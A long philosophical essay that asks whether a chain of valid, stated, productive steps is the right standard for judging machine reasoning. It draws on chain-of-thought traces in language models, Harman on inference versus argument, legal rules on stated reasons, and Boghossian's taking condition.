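# Is a chain of logical steps the right standard for judging machine reasoning?

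## The everyday picture of reasoning and how it came to be applied to machines

In the everyday sense, reasoning is reaching a conclusion from other things that support it. People usually picture it as a series of steps. In *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Quanta Magazine, July 2026), the science journalist John Pavlus described it as arriving at a sound conclusion by "linking together intermediate steps that logically follow from each ...". People have long judged one another's reasoning by this standard. They now also apply it to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because many of these models write out what look like steps before they answer.

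René Descartes took his picture of reasoning from geometry. In the *Discourse on the Method* of 1637, excerpted in English in MacTutor's *Descartes' Method*, he recalled that the geometers' "long chains of simple and easy reasonings" had led him to imagine that everything people can know is connected in the same way. He resolved to accept only what he clearly knew to be true, to divide each difficulty into parts, to move from the simplest matters to the more complex, and to review the whole until he was sure he had left nothing out.

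According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descartes' Method*, Descartes gave his most detailed account of the method in *Rules for the Direction of the Mind*, a treatise he never finished. In it he separated two ways of knowing something for certain. Intuition is seeing at once that a thing is so, as anyone sees that a triangle has three sides. Deduction is for conclusions that can't be seen at once. The mind moves from one proposition to the next and sees clearly that each link holds. Someone who has learnt how A relates to B, B to C, C to D and D to E does not yet see how A relates to E, and has to run through the series several times, until hardly any of it depends on memory. A single oversight, Descartes warned, "breaks the chain and destroys all the certainty of the conclusion". This rule is harder to meet the longer the chain is. If a reasoner gets each step right 99 times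 in 100, and errors are independent, the chance of completing 100 steps without an error is only about 37 per cent (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37).

Descartes also thought that nobody becomes a mathematician by memorising other people's proofs. The person reasoning has to work through the chain in their own mind. Schools also want pupils to write the chain down. An answer without the working earns few marks, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, because teachers use the working to follow the reasoning.

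Together, these ideas can be called the *chain standard*, the view that good reasoning is a series of steps, each following from earlier ones, which produces the conclusion and which the reasoner can state. The standard has four requirements.

1. Steps: something lies between the question and the conclusion.
2. Step validity: each step follows from what came before it.
3. Production: going through the steps is what brings the reasoner to the conclusion.
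4. Statement: the reasoner can say what those steps were.

A piece of thinking can meet some of these requirements and fail others. Anyone who can read the steps can check their validity, because validity depends on how the sentences relate to one another. Whether the steps produced the conclusion depends on cause and effect inside the reasoner, which reading alone does not settle. Stating one's steps means reporting the ones that produced the conclusion, so a different set of steps to the same conclusion does not meet that requirement, however good it is.

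### Machines that write out steps

Researchers applied the picture to machines long before there were language models. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, recounts Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's early hypothesis that a system for manipulating symbols, such as a digital computer, has everything general intelligence requires. In the 1980s companies built expert systems, programs that ran on rules in which human specialists had tried to capture what they knew. These programs often failed in new situations. Mitchell's explanation is that the specialists' judgements also relied on common-sense knowledge they were unaware of, so they never put it into the rules.

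Nobody writes rules of that kind for a language model. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe it as an artificial neural network, made of layers of simple units joined by connections with numerical weights. The network processes text as *tokens*, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next, written P(token_i | token_1, …, token_{i−1}). After "To be or not to", the token "be" might get the highest probability. The program adds a likely token to the text and repeats the process on the longer text until the reply is complete. During pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve these predictions over a corpus that often contains trillions of words. Developers then train the network on sample conversations and on replies that people have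 ranked, to make it useful as an assistant.

Each run through the network's layers produces one token and can perform only a limited number of operations in sequence. Some problems need a longer sequence. If the model writes other text before its answer, the network runs more times, and later runs can use partial results from that text. Millière and Buckner report that this lets models solve problems that a single run cannot, including inherently serial ones. The intermediate text is called a chain of thought, or *trace* for short.

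In 2022 researchers found that they could get traces by prompting for them. Mitchell describes this work in *Can Large Language Models Reason?*, an essay that predates today's reasoning models. Wei and colleagues at Google Research gave a model one or more sample problems with the solution steps written out, followed by a new problem. The model continued in the same manner, giving the steps first and the answer last, and its results on mathematical word problems and common-sense questions often improved dramatically. One drawback was that whoever wrote the samples often had to know already how to solve the problem. A later paper replaced the samples with the words "Let's think step by step", which also raised scores substantially. It remained unclear why prompting for steps worked, and Wei and colleagues wrote that their results left open whether the network was actually "reasoning".

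A *reasoning model* is a language model trained to write a trace without being asked. The first was OpenAI's o1, in 2024. Developers typically train these models with reinforcement learning, which uses rewards to make whatever led to success more likely in future. Mathematics and programming suit this method well because a computer can check whether a proof is correct or code runs. In the simplest version, the model makes many attempts at a problem, each with a trace and a final answer. A program scores each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make text like that in the successful attempts more probable.

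In this kind of training, the model produces a trace *t* and an answer *a*, and the reward *R(a)* depends only on the answer. Training raises the average reward over the pairs (*t*, *a*) that the model produces, so it favours any way of writing traces that tends to be followed by right answers, whatever the reason. Sound steps may well be the best way to get right answers on hard problems, in which case training will favour them, but only indirectly. The reward also doesn't depend on *faithfulness*, the degree to which a trace reflects the process that produced the answer. Pavel Izmailov, a researcher at New York University who was on Anthropic's original reasoning-model team, told Quanta Magazine that the chances of reinforcement learning giving models an incentive to write faithful traces were "not very high".

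### Four ways to reach 408

A trace can meet some of the four demands and fail others, as a simple multiplication shows. Someone asks a model for 17 times 24, and it correctly answers 408. Here are four invented traces that might have come before the answer.

In the first case, the trace reads 17 × 20 = 340; 17 × 4 = 68; 340 + 68 = 408. The network began without an answer, computed and wrote down the two partial products, and used both to get the total, so it fully met the chain standard.

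Now suppose the model writes exactly the same text, but its answer, 408, was settled before the first token. The problem may have appeared so often in the training data that the network could produce the answer directly, much as many people know 12 × 12 without working it out. The steps are valid, but they did not produce the answer or state what did. This is a *post-hoc trace*, one written after the answer was settled.

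Another model writes: 17 × 20 = 350; 17 × 4 = 58; 350 + 58 = 408. Both products are wrong, by ten in opposite directions, and the errors cancel. If the model really did add those two numbers, then the steps produced the answer and the trace states them honestly. Only step validity is missing. The luck would run out on 17 × 21, where the same slip gives 350 + 17 = 367 and the right answer is 357. (It is also possible that the model had 408 from somewhere else and the faulty lines played no part, in which case production and statement fail as well.)

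The last trace is a row of dots. It makes no statements and contains no steps that could be valid. The dots may still help, because they give the network extra runs before it has to answer. Researchers at New York University reported in 2024 that such filler can work in place of a readable trace. Perhaps the network does go through orderly steps during those runs, but if so, they happen inside the network and the trace does not state them.

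| Trace before "408" | Steps | Step validity | Production | Statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct working, used to get the answer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Same working, answer already settled | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Two slips that cancel, both used | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Row of dots | None written | No | No written steps to do it | No |

A teacher who looks only at the final answer gives all four full marks, as does the reward *R(a)*. One who reads the working will reject the cancelling slips and the dots but pass the post-hoc trace, which is identical on the page to the working that the model used. Telling those two apart requires intervening, for example by changing 68 to 58 in the written text, letting the model continue from there, and seeing whether the answer becomes 398. If the model still answers 408, the test is inconclusive, since the model may have ignored the figure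 or corrected it.

The difficulty seems smaller with people, at least when they work on paper. Someone who writes out a proof line by line relies heavily on each line to write the next. Millière and Buckner point out that a reasoning model may not use its steps this way, even when its trace looks like a written proof.

### Major results and a dispute about how models reach them

The question matters more now that models can do more than arithmetic. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that a general-purpose reasoning model had disproved a longstanding conjecture about the unit distance problem, Paul Erdős's question of how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Outside mathematicians checked the proof. OpenAI followed with a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, in September and 706 further results in October, according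 to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, found with the company's model Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed.

Alpöge's proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day later. By then, dozens of people had compiled the code, and two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem it proves is the Riemann hypothesis exactly as stated in Mathlib, the mathematics library on which the proof builds. Several proof checkers, some from third parties and written in different programming languages, had also accepted the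 proof.

Descartes could hardly have imagined such a chain of reasons, in which every link has been checked but which no human has gone through. Alpöge conceded that he was not yet expert in the parts that Claude had worked out, and that his own summary of them "might make zero sense". The Lean code is also a finished proof, distinct from the trace that Claude wrote on the way to it. Checking it establishes that the steps of the proof are valid, but not how Claude found them.

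Researchers disagree sharply on that matter. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the model behind the unit distance proof "is reasoning like a human would", and that anyone could look at the chain of thought. OpenAI had released only a summary of it, which two human experts had rewritten with the help of another model. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all keep the raw traces of their reasoning models private, so outsiders can do little to test the claim on the strongest systems.

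Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University calls traces "mumblings". His working hypothesis is that a model does something between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching, and that the trace helps it retrieve useful material from its training, much as people mutter to themselves to jog their memory. If he is right, the meaning of the words hardly matters. Kambhampati accepts that the models work, and has called these "wondrous times", but he disputes the explanation of how they work.

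Bubeck finds it more productive to discuss what the models can do than to argue over how they do it, and for mathematics that is a fair position. Mitchell largely agrees. She gives the example of AlphaFold, Google's program for predicting protein structure, which seems to work although nobody understands the statistical associations it uses. But she also wants models to reach right answers for the right reasons, so that people can trust them in fields where they can't verify the results. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she describes a student who has memorised a textbook solution without grasping the principle, and who can't cope when the problem changes slightly. A Lean checker would pass that student's memorised solution. Someone who asks a model for a diagnosis or legal advice has no Lean checker, and may have only the answer and the trace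 to judge by.

The field's vocabulary makes it harder to think clearly about machine reasoning. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, McDermott (1976) criticized "wishful mnemonics", the practice of naming part of a program after the ability its author hopes it has. He wrote that a researcher who calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND is begging the question "until proven innocent", and is most likely to mislead himself. He advised calling the loop G0034 and then seeing whether one could convince anybody that it does some part of understanding. Mitchell found the same habit in the names of tests. Programs that beat the human score on benchmarks such as the General Language Understanding Evaluation were described in headlines as better than people at understanding language, although the tests covered only very limited versions of that ability and many could be passed by using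 shortcuts.

The names "reasoning model" and "chain of thought" imply that the machine reasons. "Chain of thought" also implies, before anyone has checked, that a series of thoughts produced the answer and that the text states those thoughts. Even "trace" suggests a mark left by some process. Dismissive descriptions can mislead too. Millière and Buckner describe a "redescription fallacy", the inference that a model cannot reason because all it does is predict the next token. That description fits the network's initial training task, but it leaves out the later training and does not explain what the network learned to do in order to predict so well.

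## The difference between an argument and the process of reasoning

"Reasoning" can mean working out what to think, or it can mean something a person produces, such as a page of steps. The chain standard treats the two as one, because it requires the steps on the page to be those that led to the conclusion. The Princeton philosopher Gilbert Harman thought this was a confusion. In *Logic and Reasoning* (1984), he wrote that reasoning is not argument or proof but "a procedure for revising one's beliefs".

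An *argument* here is a set of propositions arranged as premises, intermediate steps and conclusion. It is an abstract structure that nobody has to believe. Harman (2011) noted in *Moral Reasoning*, a lecture outline, that even the person presenting an argument may not accept its premises. An *inference* is a mental event in which a person comes to accept one thing on the basis of others. Some philosophers require more, such as Paul Boghossian, whose "taking condition" says that the person must also take the premises to support the conclusion. If Harman is right, logic is a theory of arguments, so checking every written step shows nothing by itself about how the reasoning took place.

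### What implies what, and what to believe

Harman's case starts from the fact that reasoning can remove beliefs as well as add them. People often think something over and end up less sure than they were, having dropped a belief without replacing it. An argument has no equivalent step, because it draws a conclusion from its premises without removing any of them.

Harman's next premise is that the rules of logic are about propositions, not believers. Textbooks often present *modus ponens*, the best-known rule, as "From p and if p then q, infer q", which sounds like advice. *Notes on Practical Reasoning* (Harman, 2011) restates it as the claim that a conditional and its "if" part together imply its "then" part. That claim is always true, and it doesn't mention what anyone believes or should believe.

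The third premise is that any matching rule about belief has exceptions. The obvious candidate is that anyone who believes p, and believes that if p then q, should also believe q. Suppose a woman believes that if the light in the bakery is on, the bakery is open, and she sees that the light is on. By this rule, she should believe that the bakery is open. But then she tries the door and finds it locked, with a notice saying that the baker is away until Monday.

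Her two beliefs still imply that the bakery is open, but it would be more sensible to give up one of them than to accept that conclusion. Perhaps the baker forgot to switch off the light, in which case the conditional was false. Or perhaps she saw a street lamp reflected in the glass, and the light was never on. Logic shows only that three things cannot all be true: that the light is on, that the bakery is open if the light is on, and that the bakery is closed. To decide which to reject, she needs other knowledge, such as how likely the baker is to leave the light on and whether a street lamp could be reflected in the window.

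The candidate rule also fails when there is no evidence against q, because most consequences of a belief are not worth believing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normative Status of Logic* gives the example of someone who believes that she is wearing blue socks. It follows that she is wearing blue socks or pigs can fly, along with infinitely many equally useless things. Harman thought it would be irrational to fill one's memory with them, since a finite mind would have no room left for anything else. His point was about beliefs that take up space in memory, and he allowed that people implicitly believe many things they have never thought of, such as that 10,002 + 1 = 10,003.

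Harman also found exceptions to the more modest rule that people should not hold contradictory beliefs. Someone who discovers a contradiction may lack the time or ability to find its source, and may do best to leave it alone for now and avoid reasoning from it. The preface paradox raises another problem for the rule. Suppose a historian has checked each of the 100 claims in her book and is 99 per cent sure of each. If errors are independent, the chance that all 100 are true is about 37 per cent, as it was for the hundred-step chain. She has good reason to believe each claim, but also to believe that at least one is false. Those beliefs cannot all be true, yet it is hard to say which she should give up.

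Harman concluded that the principles of good reasoning must come from something other than logic. He proposed that people should change their views no more than they have reason to, and should try to make their beliefs coherent, largely by having some explain others.

### The order of the steps

A person can still write down an orderly argument at the end, but Harman pointed out that this does not mean the reasoning behind it was linear. He thought the process was almost certainly highly parallel, with many beliefs adjusting to one another at once until they fit. He drew support from experiments on simulated trials, in which people's views of the evidence shifted to suit their verdicts.

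An argument can even reverse the order of the reasoning. Someone who measures a flagpole's shadow and knows the angle of the sun may conclude that the pole is ten metres high because that height would best explain the shadow. When the explanation is written out as an argument, it starts with the height of the pole and the angle of the sun and ends with the length of the shadow, so the person's conclusion is one of the premises. Harman borrowed the flagpole from the philosopher Sylvain Bromberger to test a theory of his own, but it also illustrates a remark in his later outline, that the conclusion of the reasoning may not be the conclusion of the argument.

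In that outline Harman went further and suggested that most reasoning has no argument attached to it. He pointed out that people are bad at constructing arguments, which is why universities teach first-year courses in logic. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because people can follow rules without being able to write them down, as native speakers of a language do. Being bad at formal arguments therefore doesn't show how people think. The flagpole example is better evidence, because the written argument is flawless but still gets the order of the thinking wrong.

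### Does logic bear on changing one's mind?

According to Besson (2012), in *Logical knowledge and ordinary reasoning*, philosophers widely accept Harman's account of ordinary reasoning as reasoned change of view, but they are much less willing to accept that logic has no special part in it. Harman himself admitted in 1984 to feeling, "perhaps irrationally", that logic must have something special to do with reasoning. He tried to explain this by suggesting that people find some implications immediately intelligible, and that these help them see how their beliefs fit together, but he could not show that these implications were specifically logical. "Today is Friday, so tomorrow is Saturday" is as obvious as any instance of modus ponens, and whether it counts as logic depends on which words one counts as logical.

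Harman's book *Change in View* considers the rule that people should believe the *obvious* consequences of what they believe. Harman objected that a series of obvious steps can reach any logical consequence, however remote, so the rule would require people to believe them all. Feldman (1989), reviewing the book, found a faulty step in this objection. Suppose P obviously implies Q, and Q obviously implies R, but P does not obviously imply R. The rule requires someone who believes only P to believe Q, but not yet R, because the person does not yet believe Q. Feldman is right about that, but the rule still has a problem, because a person who obeyed it would come to believe Q, would then have to believe R, and so on down the chain. The rule would also require people to believe the consequence about the socks and the pigs, since it is an obvious one.

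W. M. Knorpp, whom Besson cites as a dissenter, made a broader attack in 1997, arguing that reasoning is not always a matter of revising beliefs and that logic is of the utmost relevance both to reasoning and to belief revision. The first claim seems correct. A mathematician who assumes that there is a largest prime number to see what follows does not believe the assumption. She is still reasoning, and much of her work before she reaches the contradiction is tracing implications. Harman could answer that she ends up with a new belief, that there is no largest prime, but that describes only the end of her work.

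Logic bears on belief revision only if a sound rule connects them. John MacFarlane calls such rules *bridge principles*, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out 18 forms that he distinguished. One important difference between them is where the "ought" goes. Write O for "it ought to be that", A for "she believes the premises" and B for "she believes the conclusion". The rule that failed at the bakery has the form A ⊃ O(B): if she believes the premises, she ought to believe the conclusion. The alternative is O(A ⊃ B): it ought to be that, if she believes the premises, she believes the conclusion. She can comply with this one by giving up a premise, as she should. To handle the socks example, one can weaken the rule again so that it forbids only believing the premises while *dis*believing the conclusion, which leaves her free to ignore the pigs.

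The preface paradox needs a further repair, and Hartry Field has proposed one that uses degrees of confidence. If premises A₁ to Aₙ imply C, and cr stands for a person's confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, then it ought to be that

cr(C) ≥ cr(A₁) + … + cr(Aₙ) − (n − 1).

The bakery argument has two premises, so her confidence that the bakery is open should be at least her confidence that the light is on, plus her confidence in the conditional, minus 1. If the notice has lowered her confidence that the bakery is open to 0.05 and she remains 0.95 sure that the light is on, she can be at most 0.10 sure of the conditional. To keep the conditional at 0.95, she would have to lower her confidence that the light is on to 0.10 or less. For the author with 100 claims, each held at 0.99, the confidences add up to 99, and subtracting 99 (one less than the number of claims) leaves 0. The rule then sets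 no minimum on her confidence that the whole book is true, so the paradox goes away.

Knorpp has a good case that logic is relevant to changing one's mind. Steinberger, in *Consequence and Normative Guidance*, also argues that a bridge principle can meet Harman's challenge. Besson proposes a weaker connection, in which knowing modus ponens gives a person a reason to draw the conclusion, though other reasons may outweigh it. Some formal theories of belief revision also have logic built into them. The dominant one, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* explains, represents a person's beliefs as a set that contains everything that follows logically from them. No human has such a set of beliefs, so the theory describes an ideal and does not answer Harman's point about clutter.

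These replies give the chain standard little support. Field's rule limits which degrees of confidence a person may hold at the same time. The woman at the bakery satisfies it if her degrees of confidence fit together, whether she worked through the possibilities in order or just saw the notice and felt her confidence drop. None of the bridge principles requires her to go through the steps of an argument, let alone to reach her conclusion by them. The validity of steps is a property of an argument, and Harman's critics have given no reason to infer from it what process produced a conclusion, or to infer validity from the process.

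### Finding a proof and publishing it

In 1938 the philosopher Hans Reichenbach drew a related distinction between the context of discovery, in which someone comes up with an idea, and the context of justification, in which they show that it is right. The difference is easy to see in mathematics, because its standards of justification are very strict and mathematicians have written a good deal about how they made their discoveries.

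Henri Poincaré thought psychologists should take a strong interest in how mathematicians create because, as he explained in *L'Invention Mathématique*, this is the activity in which the mind seems to take least from the outside world. His most famous example, quoted in Quotewise, comes from his work on what he called Fuchsian functions. He had left his home in Caen for a geological excursion, and the journey had put mathematics out of his mind. As he stepped onto an omnibus in Coutances, he realized that the transformations he had used to define these functions were identical with those of non-Euclidean geometry. Nothing in his earlier thoughts seemed to have led up to the idea. He sat down and went on with a conversation, but felt "a perfect certainty". He verified the result at his leisure, "for conscience' sake", after he returned to Caen.

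Poincaré attributed the idea to long unconscious work. He could not state the steps of that work, and the steps he later wrote down had not produced the idea. His proof therefore resembles the post-hoc trace for 17 × 24, in which the answer came first and the working afterwards. Nobody considers this a flaw in the proof, because a published proof is meant to give reasons to accept the theorem. It is not an account of how its author found the theorem, so it cannot misreport the discovery. Writing the proof also gave Poincaré a way to check the idea. He warned in the same essay that the feeling of certainty sometimes deceives, and that mathematicians discover this only when they try to construct the proof.

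Hadamard, another French mathematician, said that a lecture by Poincaré inspired his own study of mathematical invention, which has separate chapters on unconscious discovery and "the later conscious work". He asked many of his contemporaries how they thought. According to Harriss and Stange (2026) in *Mathematical Illustration*, he concluded that many mathematicians do not think directly in words or symbols, and that their thinking is often visual or even felt as movement. Hadamard distinguished this kind of thinking from the formal words needed to prove a result.

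In *On proof and progress in mathematics*, the American geometer William Thurston wrote that mathematicians apparently don't rely on the formal rules of deduction while they are thinking. They keep a fair amount of a proof's logical structure in their heads and break the proof into intermediate results so they don't have to hold too much at once. They also use spatial imagination, metaphor and a sense of process. Many excellent mathematicians don't know the standard formal usage of "for all" and "there exists", although they perform the reasoning that these expressions encode.

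Thurston described how a proof takes longer to communicate as its presentation becomes more formal. One specialist can often explain the solution of a significant problem to another in minutes, using gestures and drawings. Presenting the same proof in a talk to people in the subfield takes an hour, and the written paper is 15 or 20 pages long and takes them hours or even days to read. Writers translate their ideas into symbols and logic, and readers try to translate them back. When Thurston read a paper in a field he knew well, he looked for the thoughts "between the lines", and he often found the formal details redundant once he had the idea.

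These are eminent people's reports about their own minds, so they deserve some caution. Thurston also had a stake in the matter, since Harriss and Stange recall that he was answering Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who had complained in 1993 that he never fully published the proof of one of his major results and that the gap had become a roadblock for others. Jaffe and Quinn also pointed to the Italian school of algebraic geometry, which by their account collapsed after a generation of brilliant speculation. But the dispute was mainly about mathematicians' obligations to one another when they publish. In their *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn praised Thurston's essay but objected that it steered the discussion away from "the ultimate goal of proof in the written record". One can accept that goal and everything Thurston said about how people think. Anyone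 in the field can also observe a few minutes' talk growing into a 20-page paper, without relying on introspection.

### When the origin of a conclusion matters

A referee can check a proof without knowing whether its author found it on a bus, in a dream or with a machine. The origin may affect who gets the credit and how suspiciously people read the proof, but not whether its steps hold. Mathematicians accept the computer-checked proof of the four colour theorem on this basis.

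American courts take nearly the opposite approach when they review the decisions of federal agencies. Under *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943), they judge an agency's order only on the grounds the agency relied on when it made the order. In that case, a utility company's managers had bought some of its preferred stock while the company was reorganising. The Securities and Exchange Commission refused to let them exchange that stock for shares in the new company on the same terms as other holders, because it believed earlier court decisions on the duties of people in positions of trust forbade it. The Supreme Court found that those decisions did not forbid it. The Commission's lawyers then defended the order by citing the agency's own experience with reorganisations, but the Court refused to consider this new ground and sent the case back. The Commission reached the same result again, this time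 based on its experience and the aims of the statute, and the Court upheld the order in 1947.

If a published proof has a gap, anyone may fill it, and the theorem is then as secure as if the author had got it right. In *Chenery*, a good argument for the Commission's order was available in 1943, but the Commission had not relied on it, and only the Commission could fill the gap.

Courts do not usually ask whether an official's stated reason was the real one, but the Supreme Court did in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). Wilbur Ross, the Secretary of Commerce, had decided to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census. He said the Department of Justice needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. But the record showed that Ross had begun taking steps towards the question about a week after he took office, with no sign that voting rights were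 on his mind, and that his staff had approached other offices for a request before the Justice Department supplied one. The Court held that the law allowed such a question and that the evidence before Ross could support his choice. Because the only reason he had given appeared to be contrived, the Court nevertheless sent the decision back, and the question did not appear on the census.

Even here the Court did not require a full history of the decision. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that a court may not reject an agency's stated reason simply because the agency also had unstated ones. The stated reason must be genuine but can be incomplete, which is a much weaker standard than full faithfulness.

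The same contrast exists within law, because courts use both approaches. Justice Felix Frankfurter observed in the 1943 *Chenery* opinion that an appeal court will uphold a lower court's correct decision even if the lower court gave the wrong reason. The appeal court can answer the legal question itself, so sending the case back would waste time. It cannot do this for an agency, because Congress has given certain judgements to the agency and not to the courts. Ross could lawfully have included the census question or left it out, so there was no correct answer for a judge to find. The decision's authority had to come from the right official having made it, for a reason that the public and the courts could examine.

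How someone reached a conclusion therefore matters little when others can establish it for themselves, and a great deal when its standing depends on someone having exercised judgement. It can also matter when a conclusion is hard to check. A doctor's reasons do not change whether a patient has a disease, just as a mathematician's reasons do not change whether a theorem is true. But the patient usually cannot verify the diagnosis, and has to decide whether to trust it partly by how the doctor reached it. If the doctor guessed, a correct diagnosis is no reason to rely on the next one.

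## What makes one thought's leading to another an inference

A doctor reads a patient's test results and names a disease. She may have inferred the diagnosis from the results, or the results may only have reminded her of an article she read that morning, which brought the disease to mind. In both cases one thought caused another, so inference must involve more than causation.

Boghossian (2018), in *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, illustrates the problem by describing a depressive man who, whenever he thinks that he is having so much fun, goes on to think that there is so much suffering in the world. The content of the first thought matters, since a thought about bus timetables would not have the same effect. But he does not treat his fun as evidence that anyone is suffering, and it would be odd to accuse him of drawing a hasty conclusion.

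The example is a problem for production, the third requirement of the chain standard. The depressive's first thought causes his second, but he has not reasoned.

### The taking condition

Boghossian's solution is the *taking condition*, which requires a person who infers to take the premises to support the conclusion and to draw the conclusion because of this. The depressive does not meet it, since he does not take his fun to support anything. McHugh and Way (2016) stress in *Against the Taking Condition* that "taking" has to mean representing the premises as support, whether in a belief, an intuition or some other state. If it just meant whatever separates inference from mere causation, the condition would be empty.

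Boghossian goes through the things that people call inference, starting with the most deliberate:

- **Fully explicit reasoning.** Someone considers a proposition she believes and asks what else it gives her reason to believe. She sees that a conclusion follows, knows the principle that makes the step a good one, and accepts the conclusion for that reason. People do this when they work out a proof.
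- **Explicit reasoning without the principle.** She does all of this but could not say which principle makes the step good.
- **Quick inference.** Someone remembers that it rained last night and at once concludes that the streets are wet. She does not ask herself a question or think about support.
- **Inference in children.** A boy playing hide-and-seek sees a girl's bicycle leaning against a tree. She would not have left it there if she were hiding behind that tree, so she must be behind another. He may be too young to have the idea of one thing supporting another.
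- **Animals.** A piping plover pretends to have a broken wing to lure predators from its nest, but stops doing so for an animal that it has learnt is harmless. The philosopher Hilary Kornblith counts this as reasoning.
- **The visual system.** Psychologists often say that it infers a three-dimensional scene from what reaches the eyes.
- **Computers and other machines.**

Boghossian then uses three features to pick out which of these matter to epistemology, the theory of knowledge and justified belief. *Basing* means that the person establishes the premises as her reason for believing the conclusion. *Quality* means that others can assess the belief as resting on good or bad reasons. *Responsibility* means that they can hold her to account for having reasoned well or badly. He lists responsibility separately from quality because a process such as digestion can go well or badly even though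 nobody has direct control over it.

All the human cases pass, including the boy's, and adults do tell children not to jump to conclusions. Boghossian excludes the plover because he doubts that it could have done otherwise, and the visual system because people don't have rational control over it. In his only sentence on machines, he says that nobody holds them responsible for their reasoning, and that at best people hold their designers, builders or users responsible.

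Boghossian's basis for excluding machines is weak. He acknowledges that he is stipulating which notion of inference interests him, and his reason concerns how people treat machines rather than what happens inside them. A machine's conclusions might be based on its premises even if nobody would blame the machine.

Quick human inferences also pose a difficulty for the taking condition. Someone who moves straight from rain to wet streets does not seem to take the rain to support her conclusion. Boghossian replies that she does so tacitly. A new phone owner learns the steps for unlocking it one by one and soon performs them while thinking of something else, but she can still recall them when the phone fails to open. He thinks a grasp of what supports what guides quick inference in the same way, and that people reveal this grasp when they put "so" before the conclusion.

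### Carroll's regress

In 1895 Lewis Carroll published a dialogue in which a tortoise asks Achilles to make it accept a conclusion from Euclid. The tortoise grants (A) that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and (B) that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing, but it does not yet grant (Z) that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles asks it to accept (C) that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The tortoise adds C to its premises and still does not accept Z. Achilles now needs (D) that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true, and so on forever. However many premises the tortoise accepts, it still has to move from them to the conclusion, and adding another premise cannot replace that step.

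The taking condition seems to require something very like C. Boghossian distinguishes two places where a regress could start. The *ingress* regress concerns how a person comes to take the premises to support the conclusion. In McHugh and Way's example, a detective believes that the fingerprints on a weapon support the conclusion that the butler did it. She would ordinarily infer this from a more general belief about fingerprints and weapons. But if every inference needs a taking, and every taking needs an earlier inference, nobody could make a first inference.

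The *egress* regress concerns how the taking leads to the conclusion. Suppose someone believes P and takes P to support Q. To get to Q she apparently has to combine the two, which looks like this:

1. P supports Q.
2. P.
3. Therefore, Q.

This is itself an inference, so it would need a taking of its own.

Boghossian once thought these problems could not be solved. He now answers the ingress regress by saying that the most basic takings come from intuition. When someone considers an instance of modus ponens, she has a vivid impression that the conclusion must be true if the premises are, and she does not infer this from anything. He answers the egress regress with the example of a tennis player who intends to hit a backhand if the ball comes to his left and a forehand if it comes to his right. This general intention controls what the player does, and he does not have to reason from it to each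 stroke.

Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, doubts that the example of the tennis player helps. The player hits a backhand because he intends to do so if the ball comes to his left and believes that it is coming to his left. Moving from that intention and belief to the intention to hit a backhand now has exactly the form of an inference, even if it happens too fast to notice.

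Smithies also finds a conflict between two of Boghossian's replies. One is that intuitions stop the ingress regress because they are conscious impressions, which can justify a belief without needing justification themselves. The other is that quick inference involves tacit takings, which are not conscious. Smithies argues that a mere disposition to have an intuition justifies nothing, so tacit takings cannot stop the regress as intuitions do. This seems to me the most serious objection to the condition as an account of everyday reasoning, because most everyday reasoning is quick.

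### Inferring without taking

A toddler hears the front door open and says "Dada!" She seems to know that her father is home, and it is hard to see how she could know it except by inference. But she probably has no concept of support. Boghossian conjectures that children acquire one at about three or four, when they learn to distinguish how things appear from how they are. Smithies thinks toddlers and dogs can infer without the concept. He adds that the argument from responsibility would also imply that toddlers do not act for reasons, since adults do not hold them responsible for their actions, yet toddlers do act for reasons. The same reply weakens Boghossian's argument that machines do not infer.

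Adults can also be unaware of their premises. The philosopher Susanna Siegel describes someone in a post office queue who comes to think that the clerk is kind. This person is responding to the clerk's words, tone and manner, but could not say which of these led to the thought or what connects them with kindness. Siegel counts this as inference, even though the person does not reckon that one thing supports another. According to Smithies, Boghossian regards the thought in such cases as an intuition with a causal history, not a conclusion.

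Smithies answers with his own case, in which you go to bed wondering whether a friend will cancel tomorrow's bike ride and wake up knowing that he will, because rain is forecast and he never rides in the rain. If you had merely guessed the forecast, you would not know that he will cancel. So your earlier beliefs did more than trigger the new one, which depends on them for its status as knowledge, as a conclusion depends on its premises.

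Mark Richard challenges the link between responsibility and control. In his example, a light won't go on, and he finds himself thinking that he probably pulled out a wire when he changed the bulb. He did not perform the process that led to this belief, but he can keep the belief, reject it or check it, which is enough to make him responsible for it. He is like an executive in charge of quality control, who did not make the goods but must stop defective ones from leaving the factory. Boghossian objects that this makes people responsible only for the results of their reasoning, not for the reasoning itself. He also points out that checking a belief is itself explicit reasoning. Boghossian is right that not all reasoning can be automatic, but some of it may still be.

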